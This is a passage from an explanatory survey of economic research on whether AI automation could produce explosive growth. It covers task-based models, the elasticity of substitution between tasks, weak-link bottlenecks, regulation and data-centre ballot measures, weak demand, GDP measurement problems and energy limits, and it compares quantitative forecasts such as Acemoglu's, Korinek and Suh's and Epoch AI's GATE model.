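The gains also depend heavily on the elasticity. Jones and Tonetti consider an AI that is infinitely good at all cognitive work, which now earns a third of GDP. If nothing else changes, output rises by 14% with an elasticity of 0.25, 50% with 0.5 and 238% with 0.75. With an elasticity of one, output would be infinite. The 19% gain that Conversable Economist reports for replacing half of all inputs implies an elasticity of only about 0.2, whereas output would double with an elasticity of 0.5.

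The gain from automating all cognitive work also depends on what happens to the displaced workers. With an elasticity of 0.3, the gain is 19% if they stay idle. It would be 48% if they moved into manual jobs and were as productive as the people already there.

### Near-complete automation with steady growth

Aghion and colleagues use a model of this kind to explain how two centuries of automation could have left the growth rate almost unchanged. In their example, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks every year. If that fraction is 1% and the elasticity is 0.5, output grows by about 2% a year in the long run, because the same number of workers concentrate on fewer tasks each year. Growth is still 2% after 300 years, when machines do 95% of all tasks.

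In the simulation, workers still earn about two-thirds of all income even when people do almost none of the tasks. Automated products are cheap and human work is scarce, so most spending goes to human work.

This works only if automation is the sole form of progress. If the machines also keep improving, as ploughs gave way to tractors and then to combine harvesters, either growth or capital's share of income will generally rise. In another simulation, machines improve and automation proceeds at just the speed that keeps capital's share constant for 150 years, but growth accelerates throughout. So a stable labour share doesn't prove that growth will stay steady.

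Automation can also happen too fast for growth to stay on the steady path. If it takes over people's tasks faster than the economy can build machines to do them, machines become the scarce input, and growth depends on how fast they can multiply.

Aghion and colleagues also find that, with an elasticity below one, growth would explode only if machines did every task. Full automation of production makes growth accelerate if technology keeps improving. Full automation of research makes output infinite in finite time if past discoveries make new ones easier.

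With an elasticity of exactly one, no task is a strict bottleneck, so partial automation is enough. Davidson's break-even point, for example, comes when machines do about three-quarters of the tasks in both production and research.

Even full automation might leave bottlenecks. Good ideas may be running out, in which case AI would search better but have less to find. Aghion and colleagues compare this to improving the fishermen without changing what is in the pond. Physical laws are another limit, even for an unboundedly intelligent AI. Computers have become about 100 billion times faster since the Second World War, while power plants have become only modestly more efficient, and thermodynamics limits how efficient they can get.

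A very intelligent AI could find better ways to do physical work, and an economy can build more power plants without making each one more efficient. A physical limit on efficiency prevents growth only if the economy also runs short of what it needs to expand.

### What past automation implies

Jones and Tonetti estimate how much automation has contributed to growth, using data on US private business from 1950 to 2023 and on five industries over shorter periods. No statistical agency records which tasks machines do, so they used ChatGPT's Deep Research to list tasks that each sector has always needed and when machines took them over. By this measure, machines did 33% of tasks in private business in 1950, 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023. On average, machines took over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year.

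A firm usually switches to a machine once the machine costs no more than the worker, so the switch saves almost nothing at first. The gain comes later, as the machine keeps improving at the task when a worker would not have. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. A graduate today without a computer is probably not much better at writing essays or inverting matrices than a graduate in 1950.

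By one estimate, at least 87% of the technical progress in private business since 1950 would not have happened if machines had taken over no new tasks after that year but had kept improving at the ones they already did. The estimate implies that most progress has come from using better machines for more tasks.

The estimate depends on the elasticity and ChatGPT's record of automation, both of which are uncertain. Jones and Tonetti set the elasticity at 0.3, citing a review of many studies that supports this value for capital and labour. They also cite other recent studies that find 0.4 to 0.7. The elasticity between tasks should be lower than the elasticity between capital and labour, because firms can also respond to cheap capital by automating more tasks.

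If the elasticity were 0.5, the estimated loss would be 134% of technical progress, meaning productivity would have fallen without further automation. This is hard to believe, and suggests that either the elasticity is lower or ChatGPT overestimates the past rate of automation. If the true rate were half of ChatGPT's estimate, the minimum gap between how fast machines and people improve would shrink from 3.6 points a year to 0.1.

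### Two simulated futures

Jones and Tonetti next model an economy in which machines gradually take over tasks in both production and research. New ideas improve machines, better machines take over more tasks, and the extra output pays for more research. Ideas get harder to find at the rate that Bloom and colleagues estimate. The model is run under two scenarios, with machines throughout the economy improving either as they have in private business or as they have in the computer industry, where they have improved 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people.

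If past patterns continue, growth rises from 2% a year to 2.5% by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is only 13% above its old trend. For the next 75 years, it makes no visible difference whether machines eventually do every task or people keep 3% of them forever.

If the whole economy improves like the computer industry, growth starts at 4.2%, passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some tasks always require people. In a later version of this scenario, growth reaches 13% by 2040, according to Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026). In slides presented in May 2026, Jones also gives the 13% figure and concludes that growth could explode, but slowly.

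Growth of 10% a year, though held back by weak links in the model, would still be about five times the long-run average for the United States.

The slower scenario has a surprising long-run result. Its growth rate eventually approaches 19% a year, though this takes well over a century. The reason is the strength of the feedback loop, which Jones and Tonetti measure by how much output eventually rises when spending on research rises by 1%. They call this Φ. If Φ is below one, long-run growth is

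Φ × population growth / (1 − Φ)

In the slower scenario Φ is 0.95 and population grows by 1% a year, which gives 19%. In the faster scenario Φ is about 2, so growth explodes. They also give a shortcut for estimating Φ from data:

Φ ≈ [human improvement + automation rate / (1 − σ)] / growth of total output

With human improvement of 0.5%, an automation rate of 1.7%, output growth of 3% and an elasticity of 0.3, Φ is close to one. If the elasticity were 0.5, Φ would be about 1.3, and growth would eventually explode even if automation continued at its past pace. If the automation rate were half as high, Φ would be about 0.6, and long-run growth would be only about 1.5%. The data are not precise enough to show which of these outcomes to expect. The prediction that growth will accelerate only slightly over the next few decades is less sensitive to these values, as long as machines improve no faster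 than they have in the past.

In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones considers it distinctly possible that AI will accelerate growth, but he expects large gains only after machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links, the slow tasks that hold back total output. Computers can invert matrices almost instantly, for example, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. Jones also points to self-driving cars, which are still spreading more than 20 years after they completed a desert race organised by the US defence research agency DARPA in 2005. The long wait supports the idea that the last few tasks are the hardest, although machines do eventually manage some of them.

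### Work that growth can do without

Jones and Tonetti suggest that people may keep some jobs for decades, such as teaching kindergarten, rewiring renovated buildings or playing professional sport. In their model, every task is essential, so a shortage of any one limits all output. In reality, a shortage of professional footballers would not limit the construction of power plants.

Restrepo therefore distinguishes bottleneck work, which is essential for unhindered growth, from supplementary work, which is not. He assumes that with artificial general intelligence (AGI), enough computing power can do all economically valuable work. As computing expands, the economy automates all bottleneck work but may leave some supplementary work entirely to people. Total output then becomes the sum of one part proportional to computing power and another proportional to human labour.

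Suppose people produce 100 units of output, computers produce 1, and computing power doubles every year. Output grows by only 1% in the first year. After seven years, computers produce more than people do. After 14 years, output is almost doubling every year. People still produce 100 units, but this no longer limits the total and makes up only 0.6% of it. Restrepo similarly concludes that labour's share of income falls towards zero.

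Whether human-only work slows growth therefore depends on how much people want it, not just on which jobs machines will not do. If people insist on human teachers and nurses and want little more of anything else, spending will move to those services and measured growth will be slow, as Baumol's argument implies. If they are happy to consume more of what machines make, growth can be fast even if machines never teach or nurse.

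Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, describe Restrepo's results as striking predictions about a world with AGI and abundant computing resources. His long-run result does not include a timeline for reaching that world. Until then, bottleneck work that people still do could slow growth, as it does in Jones and Tonetti's model.

### How bottlenecks could give way

A low elasticity of substitution limits growth mainly when the economy can't expand the scarce input. In the earlier example of an economy that made only steel and machines, neither could replace the other at all, but output doubled every 13 months because the economy could make more of both. If machines could do every task, the economy could respond to a shortage in one task by building more machines for it. But the number of human workers hardly responds to demand.

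Bayesian Investor expects automation to happen earlier than Jones assumes, and mainly for that reason expects a growth rate of at least 30% by 2040, more than twice the rate in Jones's fastest scenario. Because they disagree mainly about how soon AI and robots will automate work, better estimates of the elasticity would not resolve the disagreement.

Substitution may also get easier over time, because firms can redesign production to avoid a slow task. Email, for example, lets people send messages without anyone carrying them. But Jones and Tonetti would count email as automation, because it is a new way to do the old task of delivering messages. An estimate of the elasticity therefore depends on how broadly a researcher defines a task, since firms can drop more tasks when tasks are defined narrowly.

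Growth can also be fast for decades before automation is complete. Suppose machines take over half of the remaining human tasks every ten years, and displaced workers can do the tasks that are left. With an elasticity of 0.5, each halving multiplies output by four, so output grows by about 15% a year. With an elasticity of 0.3, output grows by about 10% a year. After 30 years, people would still do an eighth of the tasks they do now.

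At the historical rate that Jones and Tonetti estimate, a halving takes about 41 years. Sustaining growth of 30% a year would require a halving about every five years with an elasticity of 0.5, or every four with 0.3. The economy would also need to build machines fast enough to do all these tasks, which would be difficult in the early years if factories took a year or more to build. This agrees with what Davidson and colleagues found for bottlenecks in research.

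The weak-link argument is a much stronger reason to expect growth to start slowly than to expect it to stay slow after AI and robots can do nearly everything. While people still do many necessary tasks, even unlimited AI in the other tasks raises output by a limited amount.

### When the bottleneck moves

Automation can also expose weak links that were not limiting output before. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), based on conversations with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, expects this in science. If AI agents propose hypotheses much faster, the biggest question for funders and policymakers becomes how to validate them, and peer review may struggle to keep up. These are the opinions of people who build such systems, not measurements, but they fit the task model. A laboratory that can test only ten ideas a month gains little from having a thousand to choose from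 instead of a hundred, except that the ten it tests may be better.

But if AI could predict which of the thousand ideas were most likely to work, the same ten tests could yield many more discoveries. Testing limits progress most where only an experiment can tell good ideas from bad ones.

*Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) cites a study of scientific papers from 1980 to 2025 that points to another possible constraint on growth. Natural scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, but the range of topics narrowed by 4.6%. More productive scientists may have adopted AI sooner, so AI probably didn't cause all of the difference in the number of papers. That number is also a poor measure of how much the papers add to knowledge.

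Weak incentives to innovate could also hold back growth. A firm that makes a discovery profits from it only until a rival makes a better one. In the model of Bazzichi and colleagues, some automation of research encourages firms to attempt more radical innovations. Under some conditions, though, further automation discourages them, because rivals replace each innovation too quickly for ambitious projects to be profitable. Aghion and colleagues describe an extreme case in which research still needs a human step, but new discoveries immediately make old ones worthless. Nobody would then pay for the human step, and growth would fade out. But governments and charities also fund research, and patents or prizes could restore some of the reward.

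### Measurements that would separate the two sides

The most useful number would be the rate at which machines take over the remaining human tasks. The historical estimate of 1.7% a year comes from ChatGPT's judgement of past decades, and researchers could check it against records of what workers in particular industries did. If the rate rose to 7% a year across the economy and stayed there, the number of human tasks would halve every ten years. Anthropic provides an example for one company by measuring how much of its research Claude leads, but AI companies probably automate their own work much sooner than hospitals or builders do.

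Computing's share of income is easier to track. If AI gets cheaper and computing's share keeps falling, as it has since 2000, weak links are still holding back AI's effect. A rising share would suggest that AI is taking over new tasks faster than its falling price reduces spending on it. The share should be based on what users pay for computing services, not on investment in data centres, which reflects expected demand as well as present use.

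Wages in partly automated jobs would also help show whether weak links still hold back output. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, but there are now more radiologists, and they earn more. Jones attributes this to the work radiologists do besides reading scans. When a machine does 75% of a job, the remaining 25% can become more valuable. If it does the whole job, as self-driving cars may do for Uber drivers, wages fall. Rising wages in the jobs most exposed to AI would therefore mean that people in those jobs still do something scarce, while falling wages across many of them would suggest that the weak links are disappearing.

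The elasticity is harder to measure, because most estimates come from economies where people still do many tasks. Heavily automated industries are the closest examples we have of a highly automated economy. By ChatGPT's count, machines already do more than 85% of the tasks in making computers and electronics. Researchers could examine whether the remaining human tasks there limit output or whether firms find ways around them. This evidence would be imperfect, because a single industry can hire workers from the rest of the economy, which the whole economy can't do. William Nordhaus's tests for an approaching singularity avoid this problem by using economy-wide data on growth and capital.

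## Regulation, demand and physical limits on fast growth

Even if machines could do every job and factories could reproduce within a year, laws, weak demand or a shortage of energy might still keep growth slow. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, estimate how likely each of nine such obstacles is to prevent explosive growth. They use the same 30% threshold as Davidson, but measure growth from the previous peak in GWP, so a recovery from a disaster doesn't count.

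### Three drivers and nine objections

They see three ways in which AI could produce such growth. If AI workers also do research, doubling every input more than doubles output, and growth accelerates. Even without better technology, AI workers could multiply fast enough if they cost about $15,000 each and the economy saved 20% of its output. And if machines took over most tasks within about a decade, the one-time rise in output could temporarily push growth above 30%.

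| Objection | Chance that it blocks explosive growth | Erdil and Besiroglu's main reply |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation holds AI back | 10–33% | Few governments would give up such large gains for decades |
| Land, energy or capital runs short | 10–33% | Land and energy use could grow about a hundredfold or more |
| Automation takes many decades | 10–33% | The last tasks add the most output, so growth would surge at the end |
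| AI is too unreliable to work unsupervised | 10–33% | People would have to supervise a large share of all tasks |
| Statistics miss the growth | 10–33% | Past errors in GDP show no consistent bias |
| Research gets too hard | 1–10% | Cheap AI workers can produce fast growth without new ideas |
| People prefer human services | 1–10% | Output could rise eightfold even if people kept a quarter of tasks |
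| Earlier inventions didn't speed up growth | 1–10% | None of them could replace workers in general |
| Physical limits | 1–10% | People use about 0.01% of the energy that reaches Earth from the Sun |

Erdil and Besiroglu think explosive growth this century is about as likely as not (33–66%) if AI can do most or all work, and they consider any estimate below 20% unreasonably low. In *Explosive Growth from AI*, Epoch AI's summary of the review, they say the strongest objections are regulation, slow automation and the difficulty of making AI do what its users intend.

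The probability of explosive growth depends on how the objections are related. If they were independent, with a 20% chance that each of the first five would block explosive growth and a 5% chance for each of the other four, the chance that none would block it would be only 27%. Erdil and Besiroglu arrive at a higher figure because they expect the objections to be correlated. AI that can get around one bottleneck could probably get around others. This is plausible for technical obstacles but less so for political ones, since very capable AI might also frighten people into regulating it more strictly.

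They may also underestimate the risk of unknown bottlenecks. Growth rates have risen about 30-fold since the start of farming, and in that time one new bottleneck, slow population growth, has stopped the acceleration. They calculate from this a 40% chance that another will appear before growth speeds up tenfold. They then lower the estimate because land, energy and capital don't seem scarce enough to stop growth, but that is weak evidence against bottlenecks that nobody has thought of.

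Since 2023, AI has quickly taken over research tasks at leading AI companies, while robots still can't do most manual jobs. This fits the version of the slow-automation objection that Erdil and Besiroglu find most plausible, in which physical work takes much longer to automate. They think the slowest realistic transition would last 30 to 40 years.

### Regulation and competition

Governments could restrict very large training runs, require human supervision in places like hospitals and courts, or limit the data companies may use for training. Large data centres are hard to hide, so limits on training runs could work for some time. But better algorithms and cheaper chips keep making a given system cheaper to train. The human brain shows that intelligence doesn't need much energy or data, so enforcement might eventually require extremely intrusive surveillance.

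Competition between countries would also weaken such rules. Erdil and Besiroglu expect AI regulation to resemble nuclear arms control, which has not stopped more countries from getting nuclear weapons. They also cite England's attempt to protect its industrial technology by banning skilled workers from emigrating and firms from exporting machines. Smugglers still got machines, blueprints and workers out from the 1780s to the 1840s, and Parliament eventually repealed the bans. This example shows how hard it is to keep a technology from rivals, but it is weaker evidence about whether countries would restrain themselves.

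Trammell (2026), in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, thinks that once machines do every job better than people, some jurisdiction will eventually let them do those jobs. A small jurisdiction would need time to affect the world economy. If a territory with 1% of world output grew by 30% a year and the rest of the world by 3%, it would take about 20 years to match the rest of the world's output, or about seven if its own output doubled every year. The territory might also need chips and raw materials from countries that could refuse to sell them. Trammell finds it plausible that slow adoption and internationally coordinated regulation could hold growth back for two or three decades.

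A delay prevents explosive growth only if it also spreads out the gains. If automation eventually raised output 10,000-fold at an even pace, the increase would have to take more than 35 years to keep growth below 30% a year. The pace would probably be uneven, because later steps in automation can raise output far more than early ones. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between tasks, automating the first 5% of tasks raises output by 11%, but going from 90% to 95% quadruples it.

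Rules that permanently reserved some essential work for people would have a larger effect. If people kept a quarter of all tasks and the elasticity were one third, output could rise at most eightfold. If that rise were spread evenly over more than eight years, growth would stay below 30% a year. The same calculation applies if AI is too unreliable to do those tasks unsupervised. Erdil and Besiroglu consider both numbers pessimistic, but Jones and Tonetti have since used an even lower elasticity, 0.3, as their main assumption. Regulation could therefore be a bigger obstacle than the review suggests, if it covers essential work.

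Some of the clearest opposition so far has been to data centres. In November 2026, voters in ten US states decided 41 local measures on data centres and favoured new limits or requirements in 40, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). Voters in the Ohio cities of Urbana and Hubbard banned data centres, with more than three-quarters in favour, according to Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms*. One measure in Kansas bans data centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day for ten years, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a requirement for public hearings on large projects.

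These votes show that large economic incentives don't always prevail. Technology companies and their allies outspent local campaigns by about 100 to 1, according to a campaign group cited in Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026). But voters were mostly worried about electricity bills, water and pollution, which developers could partly address by paying for their own power supply or building elsewhere. Many of the measures are also limited, with some lasting only 180 days and others applying only to sites that use more than 25 megawatts. National Law Review notes that state law often protects projects that already have approval, and that demand for data centres remains strong.

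Statewide restrictions would matter more. The governor-elect of Texas has called for an immediate moratorium on data centres, while President Trump supports them, according to FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026). Even if several states stopped construction, companies could still build in other states or abroad. The votes make a delay more likely, but preventing explosive growth would require lasting international restrictions.

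### Who would buy the output?

If machines do most of the work and people lose their wages, firms might have too few customers. Alex Imas illustrates this in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* with an island where 100 workers catch fish and pick coconuts for ten owners. Each owner wants only ten fish and ten coconuts a day. When machines replace all the workers, they have no wages to spend. The machines could produce 10,000 units a day, but the owners together want only 200.

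Imas then gives a numerical example in which output equals consumer spending. Workers spend 90% of any extra income, owners spend 20%, and everyone together spends another 38 regardless of income. If workers earn 60% of all income, the average share of extra income spent is 62%, and output is 38 / (1 − 0.62) = 100. AI then reduces workers' share of income to 5%. Lower prices raise the fixed part of spending to 40, but the average share of extra income spent falls to 23.5%. Output falls to 40 / (1 − 0.235), or about 52, even though the economy could produce far more than before.

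This example leaves out investment. Owners who don't want more fish can buy more machines, and that spending also creates demand. In another version, Imas calculates that investment would have to rise from 15% of output to more than 50% to keep output from falling. Interest rates might not fall far enough for that, and the economy would then shrink.

But an economy growing explosively would need very high investment. In Hanson's 2001 model, growth of 45% a year requires investing about 75% of output. If machine workers cost $30,000 each, as in an earlier example, a dollar of capital yields 82 cents a year, and investors would build without needing low interest rates. The demand objection is therefore most serious if machines are expensive, or if the boom has already used up the best investments.

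Investment can't replace consumption forever unless someone wants what the machines make. People may eventually have enough of any one product. The price of artificial light fell by a factor of 40,000 between 1800 and the 1990s, and nobody wanted 40,000 times as much light. But people started buying things that earlier generations had never imagined, such as air conditioning and video games. Owners might want longer lives or vast amounts of computing, and governments might want larger armies. A few buyers with unlimited ambitions could keep demand growing, even if most people gained little.

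Investment also depends on who saves. In a model by Seth Benzell and colleagues that Imas describes, automation lowers wages, so young people save less and the capital stock eventually shrinks. By contrast, Edhan and Hellman find that building more machine workers always increases the savings available from machine income, which helps the economy reach breakaway. Building more of them lowers human workers' income only if the machines replace people easily enough.

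In *The AI Layoff Trap*, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) explain why firms might automate even when this hurts their own industry. Suppose a worker earns $100, AI does the same job for $30, and each layoff reduces the industry's sales by $35. The firm saves $70 but shares the lost sales with all its competitors. With these numbers, firms in a very competitive industry in their model would automate twice as much as would maximise their combined profits. Spending by owners reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. In the main version of the model, firms keep producing the same amount, so weak demand lowers prices and profits but not output. The model is therefore better evidence that competition speeds up automation than that automation shrinks the economy.

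A lasting fall in demand would require several unlikely conditions at once. Marginal Revolution's *More on the economics of AGI* (2026) quotes analysts at the financial firm Citadel, who list much faster adoption of AI, almost complete replacement of labour, no government response, very little new investment and unlimited growth in computing. The last two are hard to combine, because expanding computing takes enormous investment. Imas expects governments to respond before output falls, for example by giving everyone a stake in a public investment fund like Alaska's. Weak demand could still slow growth, but Imas thinks it probably wouldn't make growth negative.

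### What GDP would record

Official statistics could also greatly understate growth, for example if agencies add new products too late. Erdil and Besiroglu consider this possibility, but cite an estimate that counting free online content would have raised measured US growth by only 0.03 percentage points a year from 1995 to 2014.

Trammell describes a measurement problem that better data would not solve. Real GDP growth averages the output growth of different goods, weighted by spending, so goods that become very cheap can lose almost all their weight, as in Baumol's cost disease. New goods can slow recorded growth in the same way, even when machines make everything.

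In one of Trammell's examples, an economy produces only food, and output grows by 5% a year. Someone then invents string quartets, whose output grows by 1% a year. People are better off because they have as much food as before and music as well. But they get less and less from extra food and spend more on music, so GDP growth falls towards 1%. If the quartets then disappeared, the economy would have as much food as if nobody had invented them, but its recorded GDP would be lower. Real GDP therefore depends on the order of events as well as on what people have at the end.

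It avoids this problem if everyone has the same tastes and divides their spending the same way at every income level. But rich people spend a smaller share of their income on food than poor people do. In an interview with Epoch AI, Trammell imagines an economy whose only product is horses. If GDP doubles whenever the number of horses doubles, enough horses would give this economy a higher GDP than any modern one. Yet many people would prefer a modern middle-class life to any number of horses.

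New goods can even keep GDP growth steady while the output of one good after another explodes. In another of Trammell's examples, the output of each good becomes infinite at some date, but by then people have moved most of their spending to newer goods that are still scarce, so GDP grows at a constant 400% a year. With other numbers, the constant rate could be low. Trammell tentatively suggests that something similar helps explain why growth has been so steady in rich countries.

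Goods in fixed supply could also dominate spending. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (2026) models an economy in which ordinary products become cheap and owners of AI and other assets spend their gains on fixed-supply goods. Trammell estimates about a one-in-three chance that something like natural beaches, historical artefacts or human contact permanently holds back GDP before its growth rate has risen more than tenfold. Trammell also allows for other reasons for slow growth, and the resulting median forecast is that GDP growth peaks at about ten times its present rate. For GWP, that is about 30% a year, the threshold for explosive growth.

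Machines could therefore multiply rapidly and transform the world while measured GDP growth stayed below 30%. Trammell suggests tracking energy use to see how quickly civilisation is using up its available resources.

### How many doublings are left

People use about 633 exajoules of energy a year, or 20 terawatts, according to *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026). Sunlight brings Earth about 8,600 times as much energy. Energy use could double about 13 times before it matched that amount, and about 44 times before it matched the Sun's total output.

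Heat could become a problem sooner. Almost all the energy people use ends up as heat. *Population Growth, Energy Use* (2018) calculates that using 12,000 terawatts would warm Earth by about 7°C, and energy use would reach that level after only nine doublings. This limit applies mainly to energy from fuels and nuclear fusion. Solar panels add less heat because much of the sunlight they collect would have warmed the ground anyway.

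| Growth in energy use | 7°C of warming from heat | All sunlight reaching Earth | The Sun's total output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% a year | 220 years | 310 years | 1,030 years |
| 30% a year | 24 years | 35 years | 117 years |
| One doubling a year | 9 years | 13 years | 44 years |
| One doubling a month | 9 months | 13 months | 3.7 years |

Physical limits are therefore a poor reason to rule out growth of 30% a year, which could last for decades. But if Hanson's economy doubled every month and energy use kept pace, it would need all the sunlight that reaches Earth in just over a year. Even the deuterium in the oceans, which could power fusion for about 25 billion years at the present rate of energy use, would last only a little over three years. The heat would make Earth uninhabitable long before then.

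Land might run out even sooner. By Erdil and Besiroglu's figures, people have built on about 1.5% of habitable land, which leaves room for six doublings if cities and factories spread as fast as output grows. Taller buildings would allow more doublings. Poorer ores would also slow growth, as Binder's estimates for copper show.

Output doesn't have to grow in step with energy use:

growth of output = growth of energy use + growth of output per unit of energy

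Energy use has grown by about 2% a year since 1964 and GWP by about 3% a year in recent decades, so output per unit of energy has been rising by roughly 1% a year, which would double it in about 70 years. If energy use stopped growing, output could keep doubling every month only if output per unit of energy also doubled every month. A thousandfold improvement in output per unit of energy would sustain that growth for only ten months.

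Computing has the most room for improvement. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that the laws of physics would allow enough computing on Earth for 10^17 virtual workers, more than ten million times the present human population. Growing from the present population to that number would take only about 24 doublings, or two years at one doubling a month. Manufacturing probably has less room, because shaping and moving matter takes energy. *Limits to green growth and the dynamics of innovation* (2019) notes that replacing lost resources and repairing environmental damage take energy too.

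The value of output is harder to limit. A better medicine or film can be worth much more without using more energy, and no law of physics caps what people would pay for it. But if people also want things that need a lot of energy, they will spend a larger share of their money on those things as energy becomes scarce, and growth will slow. *Energy Limits to the Gross Domestic Product on Earth* (2020) concludes that even 2% annual growth would reach a heat limit within a few centuries unless GDP became largely independent of energy use.

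Expanding into space would postpone the limit, but the speed of light prevents exponential growth in energy use from continuing forever. The volume a civilisation can reach grows only with the cube of time, so the growth rate of its energy use must eventually fall. By Nachtrieb and Smith's formula, energy use could grow by 3% a year until the civilisation was about 100 light-years in radius. If energy use doubled every month, growth would have to slow at a radius of about a third of a light-year, less than a tenth of the distance to the nearest other star.

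A "permanent" acceleration can therefore last only until such limits take effect. Improvements in efficiency can allow more doublings before then, but faster growth reaches the limits sooner. Thirteen doublings would make an economy about 8,000 times larger, which would take three centuries at today's pace or about a year at Hanson's.

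## Growth paths in quantitative models of AI

Physical limits leave room for decades of growth at 30% a year, but they don't determine whether or when such growth will happen. Some economists have built models to project how much AI could raise output, and when. At the low end, AI raises US GDP by less than 2% over ten years. At the high end, world output grows by 23% in 2027. The models share much of their mathematics, so most of the gap comes from differences in their inputs.

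### Multiplying tasks by savings

The economist Daron Acemoglu first circulated the best-known low estimate in 2024. The published version, *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025), relies on Hulten's theorem. Under this theorem, when an activity gets cheaper, the productivity of the whole economy rises by roughly the activity's share of GDP multiplied by the percentage fall in its costs. For example, if road haulage makes up 5% of GDP and its costs fall by 10%, productivity rises by about 0.5%.

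Acemoglu needs three numbers:

- Tasks that AI could affect account for 19.9% of GDP.
- Firms will find it profitable to use AI for 23% of these within ten years, which is 4.6% of all tasks.
- AI lowers the labour cost of those tasks by 27%. Wages are a little over half of the total cost, so the total cost falls by 14.4%.

0.199 × 0.23 × 0.144 = 0.0066

Productivity is therefore 0.66% higher after ten years, a gain of about 0.07% a year. Acemoglu lowers the ten-year gain to 0.53% because the trials behind the cost saving tested AI on tasks that are easy to learn, and he expects smaller savings on harder ones. Higher productivity attracts investment, so GDP rises more than productivity does, but still by less than 2% over the decade, as Potlogea and Ho (2025) note in *AI and explosive growth redux*.

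The result is most sensitive to the 23%. If firms used AI for every task it could affect, the gain would be 2.9%.

These inputs describe the AI of about 2023. The 27% is an average from early trials in writing and customer support, and the 23% comes from a study of computer vision. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) point out in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* that low estimates of this kind are based only on recent models such as GPT-4, not future ones. Acemoglu also left out scientific discoveries made with AI, which he thought unlikely to matter much within ten years.

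Acemoglu's view of adoption has held up fairly well. In late 2025, only 18% of US firms used AI. For mid-2026, Korinek and colleagues estimate that AI affects tasks making up 14% of all work, and assume people use AI about 10% of the time when doing those tasks. AI would then be involved in 1.4% of all work, compared with the 4.6% Acemoglu expected after ten years.

Acemoglu's view of what AI can do has held up less well. His caution about hard tasks looks most dated, now that Claude leads about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development by the company's own measure. With the gains per task that Korinek and colleagues take from more recent evidence, the same theorem implies that AI has already raised productivity by 0.25% to 0.38%, roughly half of Acemoglu's total for the decade. But even if productivity kept rising at this pace, the gain over ten years would be only 1% to 2%, barely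 visible in annual growth. A much larger effect requires AI to spread faster or take over far more work.

### The path to full automation

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) model an economy in which machines may eventually do every task. They rank tasks by complexity, which they suggest measuring by how much computing a machine needs to do each one. The complexity that machines can handle grows exponentially. Machines start out doing 61% of tasks, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5.

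In their business-as-usual scenario, the complexity of human work has no upper limit, and machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year. Output grows by 1% / (1 − 0.5), or 2% a year, as in the example by Aghion and colleagues. In two other scenarios, complexity has an upper limit, and machines can do every task after 20 years in one and after five in the other, the range Geoffrey Hinton gave in 2023 for the arrival of AGI. Both end with growth of 18% a year.

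*Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), which summarises these scenarios, stresses the complexity of tasks and the speed of AI progress. These determine when growth takes off, but they don't affect the 18% long-run growth rate, because once machines can do every task, output is proportional to capital and long-run growth follows the formula that Binder also uses.

With Korinek and Suh's values, the formula gives (0.50 − 0.04 − 0.10) / 2 = 0.18, or growth of 18% a year. The 0.04 is the discount rate, the 0.10 is wear, and the 2 is reluctance to postpone consumption. The result depends heavily on the 0.50, which is the yearly output of a dollar of capital. Growth would be 8% if a dollar of capital produced 30 cents a year, and 43% if it produced a dollar. In the earlier example with machine workers, 50 cents corresponds to a price of about $63,000 per worker. Korinek and Suh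 used a standard value from growth models rather than one based on the cost of robots or computers.

The formula also implies that people save 56% of output, compared with about a quarter in the business-as-usual scenario. If they kept saving a quarter, growth after full automation would be only 2.5% a year.

Growth can take off before automation is complete, as Aghion and colleagues also find. This is because machines replace labour as the scarce input if automation advances faster than machines can be built. With the model's initial capital, this switch would happen once machines could do 82% of tasks. Wages collapse at that point, about three years into the fastest scenario.

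In a fourth scenario, AI quickly automates a large share of work but leaves a long tail of harder tasks. Wages collapse too, but start to recover around the ninth year, when the economy has built enough machines to make workers scarce again.

Automation is the only form of technical progress in Korinek and Suh's main model. When they add a research sector that machines can automate, growth may become explosive. When they add a resource in fixed supply, such as minerals, growth eventually stops.

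### When investment sets the pace

Korinek and Suh fix the speed of automation in advance. In *GATE* (2025), a model by Epoch AI, that speed depends on how much the world invests. Investment in computer chips, and in research into better chips and algorithms, raises "effective compute", the amount of computing adjusted for improvements in software. Some of this compute trains more capable AI, which can do more kinds of task, and the rest runs digital workers, who raise output. The extra output pays for more investment.

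In the model, once training passes a certain threshold, every tenfold increase automates the same number of additional tasks. If full automation takes five such increases from there, each automates a fifth of the tasks left at the threshold, and if it takes only two, each automates half. The number of increases needed is the main influence on how fast automation happens in the model, and nobody has good evidence on it.

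With Epoch AI's default settings, growth passes 20% a year when AI can do 30% of tasks and passes 30% when AI can do 50% to 70%. Potlogea and Ho had not expected such large effects so long before full automation, because with an elasticity of substitution of only about 0.6, the tasks AI can't yet do hold back output.

The early surge is probably a level effect that happens very quickly. Under the earlier formula for bottleneck tasks, unlimited AI labour in 30% of tasks could multiply the economy's total labour input by about 2.5, provided displaced workers moved to the other tasks. If this took four years, labour input would grow by about 25% a year.

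The dates are much less believable than the mechanism. The default run has growth of 23% in 2027, nearly eight times the recent average, and Potlogea and Ho call this extremely unlikely. They tried to slow the model down with three changes:

- Companies that develop AI receive only part of the benefit of their research, so they invest less.
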